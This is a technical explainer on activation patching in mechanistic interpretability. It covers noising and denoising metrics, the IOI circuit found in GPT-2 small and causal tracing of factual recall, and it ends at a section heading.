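# Activation patching in mechanistic interpretability: causal scores, exhaustive sweeps and logit-difference metrics

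## How activation patching gives a component a causal score

Activation patching is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by reverse-engineering its computation. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt and saves its activations, the numbers that each component computes. The researcher then runs the model on a slightly different prompt and replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the output changes, that component had a causal effect on it, and the size of the change is the component's score. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation among the technique's other names.

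Researchers still commonly use activation patching. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to decide which parts of a Qwen model should keep the most compute-intensive form of attention when they converted the rest to a form that needs less compute. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a browser interface that lets people with no machine learning background patch a large model by dragging one cell onto another.

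### The parts that a patch can replace

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four). It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream.

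A layer has two kinds of part. Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position a head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values under those weights:

head output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

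Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, d is the dimension of each query vector, and softmax converts scores into positive weights that sum to one. Queries and keys determine where a head reads from, and values determine what it copies, so patching a head's query tests only where it reads from, while patching its whole output also tests what it copies. In most recent large models, several heads share one set of keys and values, as Tan and colleagues describe, so patching a shared key affects every head in the group.

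The other part of a layer is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Its individual units are called neurons. Because heads never read from later positions, a patch at one token can affect only that position and the ones after it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

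A component is any part of the model whose activation a researcher can replace. It can be as large as the whole residual stream at one layer and position or as small as a single neuron. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many patching experiments, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which gives 144 heads to test, or more if each position is tested separately.

### One experiment, step by step

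A capable model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher wants to know which parts of the model carry the identity of the landmark. The Eiffel Tower prompt is the source prompt, which supplies the activation, and the Colosseum prompt is the target prompt, which receives it.

The researcher first runs the source prompt and stores every activation of interest, then runs the target prompt and records the ordinary output. In a third run, again on the target prompt, the researcher overwrites the output of the chosen component, such as the MLP in layer 10 at the last token of the landmark's name, with the stored one. The model then recomputes everything downstream from the altered value, while the input tokens still spell "Colosseum". If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", the patched activation carried some of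 the information that distinguishes the two prompts. If the difference between the two logits doesn't change, the information either lies elsewhere or has a second route to the output.

Activation patching requires token positions in the two prompts to line up, so Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replace the key tokens with similar ones of equal length.

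To score the next component, the researcher repeats the third run with a different overwrite. The first two runs are needed only once for each pair of prompts, but each additional component requires another pass through the model. Repeating this over a chosen set of components is called a sweep. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports patches at three places in each of the 36 layers of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, at every token position, on 160 prompt pairs. That comes to 108 patches per token position for each pair, and the experiment ran in both directions.

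The source prompt determines what the score measures. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss several sources for the Colosseum prompt. Patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that track the language of the text, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark. Switching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates the parts that select which attribute to recall. A component with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however much the model depends on it, because patching leaves its activation unchanged. This is the main difference from zero ablation, which sets an activation to zero and so removes everything it carried, whether or not it is relevant to the question.

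### Noising and denoising

The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt removes or changes it. In noising, researchers put activations from the corrupted run into the clean run to see which ones break the behaviour. In denoising, they put activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to see which ones restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda treat a noising effect as evidence that the activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour, and a denoising effect as evidence that it was sufficient to restore it.

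Whether a patch counts as denoising or noising depends partly on the question. Copying activations from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run is denoising in a study of "Paris" and noising in a study of "Rome", though the computation is the same. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses prompts that lead to either a short-term or a long-term answer. It denoises twice, treating each answer as the clean one in turn, which also covers the noising experiments.

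Once the labels are fixed, noising and denoising are separate experiments that can give the same component different scores. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Only denoising the neuron restores it, because denoising the head still leaves the neuron with a random word in place of "Peace". The pattern reverses when two heads each supply a signal that is enough on its own. Noising one head then has no effect while the other still works, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. A low score in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

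Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, describe noising as the current default for measuring component importance in transformers. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write it as an intervention. Let M be the model, n a component, x the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one. Let n(x′) be the activation of n on the corrupted prompt, and L a function that reduces the logits to one number measuring the behaviour. The effect of the patch is then

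I(n; x, x′) = L( M(x | do(n ← n(x′))) ) − L( M(x) )

The "do" operator marks a value that the experimenter sets, rather than one the system produces on its own. Swapping x and x′ gives the denoising version, whose baseline is the unpatched corrupted run. Replacing n with a set of components gives the effect of patching them all at once.

A single prompt pair gives little evidence, so Kramár and colleagues average I over many pairs and take the absolute value of the average as the component's contribution. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so a component that supports the behaviour can rank level with one that works against it. And if patching a component helps on some pairs and hurts on others, the effects can cancel in the average before the absolute value is taken.

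### The indirect effect

The do operator comes from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl on causal inference, and so does the quantity that patching measures. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001, discusses a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has an effect of its own on the disease. Some of the drug's total effect therefore runs through the aspirin, which makes aspirin a mediator. To isolate that share, imagine withholding the drug from a patient but giving them exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken under treatment. Any change in their condition is the indirect effect. With x for treatment, x* for no treatment, Z for aspirin intake, Y for the outcome and E for the average over patients,

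NIE(x, x*) = E[ Y(x*, Z(x)) ] − E[ Y(x*) ]

where NIE stands for natural indirect effect. If the drug becomes the prompt and the aspirin becomes an activation, with x as the clean prompt and x* as the corrupted one, this is a denoising patch.

The quantity is hard to obtain in medicine because nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that language models do not have this problem, because a researcher can rerun the same input under any intervention.

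Terminology varies more than the formula does. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls the change in output after a patch the "indirect effect". Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow a later convention that calls Pearl's quantity the *pure* indirect effect and uses "natural indirect effect" for the noising quantity. The two quantities differ by an interaction effect, the part of a component's measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model. Pearl had already shown that the direction of the comparison matters. In his theorem, the total effect of moving from x* to x equals the indirect effect of that move minus the direct effect of the reverse move. In a transformer, which is nonlinear, the direct and indirect effects of the same move need not add up to the total, because they do so only in special cases such as linear systems.

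Vig and colleagues used the method to study gender bias in GPT-2. In their running example the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the measure of bias, y, is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". The model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, and y rose to about 13.1. The score for this edit was already a relative change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To score a single neuron they kept the word "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it had taken with "man", and computed

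y(patched) / y(unpatched) − 1

The score is relative because y varied so much from one sentence to the next. The logarithm of y is a difference between two logits, and the same edit raises it from about −2.0 to about +2.6. The shift looks much larger as a ratio of probabilities than as a difference of logits.

For attention heads, they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed the pronoun, and patched each head's attention weights. In GPT-2 small, patching ten heads, chosen one at a time for how much each added to the effect, matched the effect of patching all 144 at once. The first six chosen were in layers 4 and 5, and a randomly initialised model showed no similar pattern. This supports the idea that the effect is concentrated, but it does not show that the other 134 heads are inert. Many heads reduced the effect when added, so the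 total for all 144 is a net figure.

### From logits to a percentage

Much later work reads the output through the logit difference:

LD = logit(correct token) − logit(chosen wrong token)

The logit difference equals the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens, so a difference of 3 means the model favours the correct token by about 20 to 1. A component that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged, which is why *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends this metric over the probability or logit of a single token. With more than two candidate answers, a researcher can subtract the average logit of the alternatives. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) takes the logit of the model's original confidence rating, out of ten possible ratings, and subtracts the mean logit of the other nine.

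A raw drop of 1.5 is hard to interpret without knowing where the model started, so papers usually divide by something. For noising, one common choice is the unpatched clean value:

percent logit-difference change = 100 × (LD clean − LD patched) / LD clean

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls the same quantity "fractional logit difference decrease". A score of 0% means no change. When the clean logit difference is positive, a score above 100% means the patched model gives the wrong token a higher logit than the correct one, and a negative score means the patch made the model better at the task.

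For denoising, the usual denominator is the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

recovery fraction = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Zhang and Nanda normalise their logit differences this way. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored clean performance, and 0 means it restored nothing. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1. The formula is unreliable on prompts the model gets wrong, because the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences can be zero or negative. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) handles these cases by taking the absolute value of the gap and replacing a gap of zero with 1.

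The score depends on the denominator. Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted prompt, and noising one head in the clean run lowers it to +1.5. That drop of 1.5 is 50% of the clean value of 3, but 25% of the clean-to-corrupted gap of 6. The table gives both scores for other outcomes of this hypothetical patch.

| Logit difference after the noising patch | Percent logit-difference change | Share of the clean-to-corrupted gap lost |
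|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0% | 0% |
| +1.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| −3 | 200% | 100% |

A patch that left the model with no preference between the two tokens would score 100% on one scale and 50% on the other. The scales agree only when the corrupted logit difference is zero, which is roughly what to expect when the corrupted prompt mentions neither answer. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two answers, as in the example, the scores differ by a factor of about two. Readers therefore need to know both the denominator and the corrupted prompt to interpret a claim such as "patching this head removes half the effect".

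The averaging method can also change the score. If two prompts have clean logit differences of 4 and 0.5, and a patch lowers each by 1, the losses are 25% and 200%, which average to 112.5%. Averaging the logit differences first gives a drop of 1 from 2.25, or 44%. Prompts that the model barely got right before patching dominate the first calculation but hardly affect the second.

### Source–target combinations and circuits

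Trying "all source–target combinations" can mean three different searches. One is a search over pairs of prompts, where the source prompt supplies the activation and the target prompt receives it. Testing more pairs checks whether a score holds beyond one sentence, but it doesn't cover more components.

A causal score may instead describe a pair of components inside the model. The researcher patches the output of one component, the sender, and the receiver is the later component, or the final output, that receives the patched value. An ordinary patch changes what every later component receives from the sender, while path patching confines the change to a chosen receiver. A search over these pairs covers the model's edges, which are the direct connections from one component's output to another's input.

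The phrase can also mean pairs of locations. Researchers can patch an activation into a different layer or position from the one it came from, although the experiments described so far put it back in the same place. The patching tool in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), for example, takes separate token positions for the two prompts. A researcher can also copy a residual stream from a late layer into an early one. In a model with 36 layers, trying every source layer with every target layer takes 1,296 patches for a single pair of positions, compared with 36 when the layers must match.

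Whichever search a researcher runs, it usually produces a circuit, a subset of components or edges that the researcher claims carries out the behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed tests for such claims. One is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour after the researcher ablates everything outside it by overwriting those activations with zero, an average or another prompt's values. They measure it as |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference, M is the full model and C is the circuit. Smaller values are better. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that when the overwriting values come from a corrupted prompt, F(M) − F(C) is a noising score for patching all the components outside the circuit together.

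A circuit is complete if it still matches the model after the researcher removes the same components from both. That means |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit. Wang and colleagues illustrate the need for this second test with a model that contains two identical mechanisms, either of which can do the task. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful, but if the researcher removes that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still does the task using the other. The number of subsets doubles with each component in the circuit, so researchers can test only a sample for all but small circuits.

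## Tracing a name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used patching to trace a circuit through GPT-2 small, starting at the output and working backwards one group of heads at a time. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, describes IOI as the most-replicated task in circuit discovery and compares the output of six search algorithms with the heads from this one manual search. The heads found in the manual search depended on which connections Wang and colleagues tested.

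### The task and its prompts

In the example, "Mary" is the indirect object (IO) and "John" is the subject, which appears twice. Wang and colleagues call the first "John" S1 and the second S2. S1+1 is the token right after S1, "went", and END is the last token, "to", where the model makes its prediction.

The prompts come from 15 templates, filled with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words. All the names, places and objects are one token long, which keeps positions aligned within a template. The templates come in both name orders, so a model that always picked the first name, or always the second, would fail on many prompts.

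Over 100,000 prompts, the logit of the correct name exceeded the logit of the subject by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. Its average probability was only 49%, however, because the model also assigned probability to other continuations. A circuit that accounts for the logit difference therefore explains how the model chooses between Mary and John, but it need not explain why the model predicts a name at all.

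The source prompts use the same templates with three unrelated random names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", so no name repeats and there is no single right answer. Copying activations from these prompts into the IOI run is noising. Another IOI prompt would be a weaker source because it also contains a repeated name, so the patch would preserve that information. For the same reason, when Wang and colleagues ablate a component, they replace its activation with its average over three-name prompts from the same template.

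Because the three-name prompts mention neither Mary nor John, the two percentage scales described earlier should give about the same score.

### Path patching

An ordinary patch can't tell a head that writes the answer from a head that steers another head towards it. Both lower the logit difference when a researcher corrupts them. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two cases. It takes a clean prompt x, a three-name prompt x′, a sender head h and a set of receivers R. A receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. The procedure has four runs:

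1. Run x′ and store every activation.
2. Run x and store every activation.
3. Run x again with h set to its value from x′. Freeze every other attention head at its value from x, but let the MLPs and layer norms (the steps that rescale the residual stream before a component reads it) recompute. Record the value that each receiver would now take.
4. Run x once more with h back to normal. Overwrite each receiver with its recorded value, let everything after it recompute, and read the logit difference.

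In the notation used earlier for an ordinary patch, the third run gives each receiver r the value

r̃ = r( x | do(h ← h(x′), g ← g(x) for every other head g) )

and the score for the path is

P(h → R; x, x′) = L( M(x | do(r ← r̃ for every r in R)) ) − L( M(x) )

where L is the logit difference. A negative score means that the path supports the correct answer. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs.

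In this example, the sender is head 7.9 (head 9 in layer 7, counting both from zero) and the receiver is the query of head 9.9 at END. In the third run, 7.9 writes its three-name output into the residual stream. This would normally change the outputs of the heads in layer 8, but they are frozen at their clean values. The query of 9.9 therefore changes only because of what 7.9 wrote and how the MLPs in layers 7 and 8 responded to it. In the fourth run, 7.9 has its clean output again, and 9.9 attends with the altered query. If the logit difference falls, 7.9 matters to the task through its influence on where 9.9 attends.

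The MLPs recompute because Wang and colleagues count a path as direct if it passes through no other attention head. The task depends on moving information between token positions, which only heads can do, so they treat MLPs as part of the connection. If the MLPs were frozen too, a head whose output becomes useful only after an MLP has processed it would score zero. But because the MLPs recompute, a large score doesn't show whether the receiver depends on the head's own output or on that output as transformed by an MLP.

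Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique from one sender and its receivers to any set of paths from input to output. Their running example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

G(x) = f₁( f₀(x) + x ) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times on the right, once for each path through the network. They give each appearance its own copy:

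G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁( f₀(x₃) + x₂ ) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test whether f₁ uses the output of f₀, a researcher sets x₃ to the other prompt and leaves the remaining copies unchanged. An ordinary patch on f₀ would also change x₁, mixing the layer's effect on f₁ with its effect on the output. In this general form, a researcher can patch a path through an MLP separately from the path that bypasses it, whereas Wang and colleagues always patch the two together. The result is a deterministic version of what Pearl calls a path-specific effect.

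Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also prefer a different score, which averages the size of the change in output on each prompt. This keeps opposite changes on different prompts from cancelling out, which can happen with the average logit difference used in the IOI search.

### From the logits to the name movers

The search began with the final residual stream at END as the receiver and each of the 144 heads as a possible sender. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, so these heads contribute directly to the correct answer.

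A drop shows that a head matters but not what it does, so Wang and colleagues followed each patching step with other tests. These three heads attended from END to the indirect object with an average weight of 0.59. A head's attention to a name and the amount its output raised that name's logit had a correlation above 0.81. To check whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP, passed it through the matrices that determine what the head writes, and converted the result to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues therefore called the three heads name movers.

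Patching 10.7 or 11.10, by contrast, greatly raised the logit difference. These two heads attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. When the sign of their output is flipped, they pass the same copying test 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

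*Copy Suppression* (2023) later gave a more specific account, in which both heads suppress a token that the model is already predicting. Suppression by 10.7 leaves less for 11.10 to suppress, so when a researcher ablates 10.7, 11.10 often makes up part of the lost suppression. Up to half of the indirect effect of 10.7 runs through 11.10, so an ordinary patch on 10.7 mixes its own contribution with 11.10's response. Path patching to the logits holds 11.10 fixed, which isolates the direct contribution of 10.7.

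### From the name movers to the S-inhibition heads

Wang and colleagues next looked for the heads that cause the name movers to attend to Mary rather than John, using the name movers' queries at END as the receivers. Patching head 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 or 8.10 through those queries significantly reduced the logit difference. Patching all four together made the name movers attend less to the indirect object and more to S1. In the normal run, then, these four heads reduce attention to the subject, and the researchers call them S-inhibition heads.

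The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to S2, with an average attention weight of 0.51. They could be passing on which name is repeated or where it first occurred. The researchers separated the two with ordinary activation patching, replacing all four heads' outputs with their outputs on altered prompts. Swapping the first two names ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") keeps the repeated name but changes its first position. Replacing every name with a random one keeps the positions but removes the information about which name repeats. Making Mary the giver ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to") inverts both the repeated name and its first position. Combinations of these edits gave six conditions, with the following logit differences.

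| Name information in the patched output | Original position information | Inverted position information |
|---|---|---|
| Original repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position alone is enough to make the model prefer the wrong name, while inverting the name alone cuts the logit difference by half. Wang and colleagues fitted the six numbers with a sum:

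logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

The position variable is 1 when position matches the original and −1 when it is inverted, and the name variable is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The mean error was 7% of the baseline. Most of the information the name movers receive is therefore about position in the sentence. This position information seems to be relative, because the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, when the source prompts had a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2.

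### From the S-inhibition values to the induction keys

The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of S1 without attending to S1, so some earlier head must have written that information at S2. Wang and colleagues path-patched into the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values. The queries showed no significant direct effect, and the values mattered most.

With the values at S2 as receivers, four heads produced a significant drop. Two, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from S2 to S1. The researchers called these duplicate token heads because they attend to an earlier copy of the current token. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from S2 to S1+1, as induction heads do. When the sequence A B has occurred and A appears again, an induction head attends to B and raises the logit of B as the next token.

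Patching through the keys also identified 0.10, a "fuzzy" duplicate token head, and 5.8 and 5.9, "fuzzy" induction heads. All three support the correct answer, but their attention patterns are less clear. Patching 0.1 and 3.0 through the keys moved the logit difference in the opposite direction from patching them through the values. An ordinary patch on either head would measure only the net effect of the helpful and harmful routes.

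To test whether the duplicate token and induction heads supply the position signal, the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from prompts with altered positions. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its positions produced less than 8% of that drop.

An induction head can attend to B only if the residual stream at B records that A came before it. Heads that attend to the previous token write this information. The last step of the search therefore patched into the induction heads' keys at S1+1. Patching heads 4.11 and 2.2, which both attend mainly to the preceding token, lowered the logit difference. Patching into the induction heads' queries at S2 had no significant effect.

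Wang and colleagues checked these labels outside the task, on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 scored highest for attending to the previous token, 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to duplicates. The fuzzy head 0.10 didn't show up in this test. An induction head would ordinarily use its attention to S1+1 to predict "went" after the second "John". In the IOI circuit, its output serves as a position signal instead, but they did not work out how.

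The pairing of a previous token head with an induction head is also a simplification. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it in a two-layer model with no MLPs, where they could list the paths. They compared each set of paths with a baseline that treats the induction heads as irrelevant. The smallest set, in which the key depends only on the previous token head and the query and value depend only on the token itself, explained 28.2% of the baseline error. Adding paths, including some through heads that attend to several recent tokens, raised this to 73.5%. A search that keeps only the strongest senders at each step could miss weaker paths like these.

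*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) used the same order of receivers, from logits to name movers to S-inhibition heads, to compare models and stages of training. It replaced some of the judgement with numerical rules, such as requiring a name mover to have a copying score above 10%, and measured how much of the total effect at a step comes from heads that fit a known class.

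### Combinations the search left out

The choice of receiver at each step determined which heads the search could find next. Wang and colleagues traced the name movers' queries and ruled out their keys and values by argument. They left out the values because the name movers appear to copy the token they attend to, and the keys because the indirect object comes early in the sentence, so its key probably holds little task-specific information. The argument about keys is good at "Mary", because a transformer has no information at that point about which name will repeat. It is weaker at S2, where earlier heads have already marked the name as a repeat and could reduce attention to it through its key. Path patching into the keys would have tested this.

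The search was also limited by position. For the S-inhibition values, the senders were heads at S2, although about half of the S-inhibition heads' attention from END goes to other positions. For the induction keys, the receivers were the keys at S1+1. These choices follow the attention patterns closely, but the scores would not reflect information from other positions.

The main search also never patched MLPs, layer norms or embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens and positions at the input. The researchers wanted to understand the heads and left the MLPs for future work. A side experiment suggests that the omission matters. Ablating the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. Each of the other eleven had little effect alone, so a search that patched one MLP at a time would have found only the first. But ablating all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

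Patching from a three-name prompt also hid any head that only detects that a name should come next, because its output would be nearly the same on both prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a probable case of this problem in GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model completed with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered this rate to 82.5%, while patching the head from a prompt with a different number left it at 88.0%. They suggest that the head helps detect a number before the hyphen, which both prompts contain.

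When the search used several heads of a class as receivers together, the score measured the sender's effect on the whole group. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) described the circuit with separate query, key and value inputs and with MLPs. It connected every member of one group to every member of the next and counted 1,041 edges, which Wang and colleagues had not scored individually.

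Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) raise the related objection in *IPE* that the score for one edge includes many paths, because a change in the patched receiver can reach the output by any later route. Their automated search instead follows the change along a single complete path from input to output. On GPT-2 small, it recovered 97.5% of the components in the reference circuit but only 47.6% of the edges. They attribute the lower figure to the much larger number of possible edges, though a reference circuit that connects whole groups of heads may also include edges the model hardly uses. In either case, the evidence for which heads are in the circuit is stronger than the evidence for how they connect.

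### The 26 heads and the algorithm

The finished circuit has 26 attention heads and includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Wang and colleagues gave the number of heads as 28 in the abstract they submitted to the conference, but their paper lists 26. Eight of these are backup name movers, which became important only after the researchers ablated the three main name movers.

| Class | Heads | Receiver that revealed them | Effect of patching on logit difference | Main attention |
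|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Logits | Fell | END to IO |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Logits | Rose | END to IO |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Name-mover queries | Fell | END to S2 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0 | S-inhibition values | Fell | S2 to S1 |
| Duplicate token (fuzzy) | 0.10 | S-inhibition keys | Fell | S2 to S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | S-inhibition values | Fell | S2 to S1+1 |
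| Induction (fuzzy) | 5.8, 5.9 | S-inhibition keys | Fell | S2 to S1+1 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Induction keys | Fell | S1+1 to S1 |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Logits, with name movers ablated | Mixed roles | Varies |

Wang and colleagues summarise what the circuit does as an algorithm with three steps:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
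2. Remove every name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The duplicate token heads, with help from the induction and previous token heads, detect that the subject's name is repeated. The S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from the subject, and the name movers copy the remaining name. On its own, the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference.

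The algorithm should fail on prompts in which both names repeat, such as when the sentence "Mary had a good day" comes just before John gives something away, because its second step would remove both names and leave nothing to output. On prompts of this kind, Wang and colleagues found that the average logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model gave the subject a higher probability than the indirect object 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Repeating both names makes the task harder, but the model was still correct in more than three-quarters of cases. The three steps describe how the heads behave on the original templates, and GPT-2 small can evidently still identify the indirect object when those steps give no answer.

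## Locating factual recall under different prompts and metrics

Wang and colleagues ran their search with one kind of corrupted prompt and one metric. When researchers studying factual recall varied both on the same model, the apparent location of the facts changed. In the original study, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall such facts while the model processes the last token of the subject's name, which for "Space Needle" is "le".

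### Causal tracing with noise

Meng and colleagues' method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that needs no second prompt. To corrupt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. They then restored one activation to its clean value and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

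They averaged this over 1,000 facts that the model already completed correctly, with ten noise samples for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect they report as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 on the last subject token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. When they restored MLP and attention outputs separately at that token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where strong effects are unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

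A restored residual stream can also act through MLPs in later layers at the same position. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored the stream while freezing those MLPs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, but restoring higher layers was still effective. Freezing attention instead did not produce this pattern. They proposed that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt.

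Some facts don't fit the average pattern. The decisive token is "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric", rather than the end of the name. The layer where causal tracing locates a fact can also vary with the prompt's wording. With *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring and editing facts in language models, causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in".

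Results from newer models are mixed. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contributed more than MLPs at the last subject token in models based on Qwen. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) traced four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including one Qwen model and one initialised from it. It found the early MLP site in all four, and early attention played only a secondary role in the two Qwen-related models. Peaks were weaker and more spread out in the two masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

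### Replacing the subject instead

Noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training. Zhang and Nanda therefore repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one. They built 145 pairs of prompts with equal token counts and different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They used each prompt once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. The model gave the correct token an average probability of 49.0%. They also ran the noise version on the same prompts for comparison.

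Restoring five adjacent MLPs at a time on the last subject token produced a clear peak around layer 16 when the corruption was noise. With token replacement, the peak was barely visible, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. Across the window sizes tested, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

Noise and token replacement remove different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with Kinkakuji, which is also a landmark in a city, tests only what distinguishes the two. Noise can also erase the fact that the subject is a landmark, and restoring an MLP that carries this information could raise the probability of "Paris". Some of the higher peak under noise may therefore reflect real processing of the subject that token replacement leaves intact. Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory, and noise does not always give the sharper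 peak. In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, token replacement gave up to four times the concentration on addition and subtraction, and the two methods nearly matched on multiplication.

The strength of the noise also matters. Meng and colleagues found that noise of one standard deviation, instead of three, damaged the prediction too little for them to tell which activations restored it.

Zhang and Nanda next restored MLPs at every token position and measured the effects by probability and by logit difference. They summed the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens. With token replacement, this ratio was 4.33 by probability but only 1.22 by logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the middle tokens mattered more than the last one by logit difference. The special role of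 the last subject token, which is half of the original claim, therefore depends heavily on measuring probability.

### Restoring several layers at once

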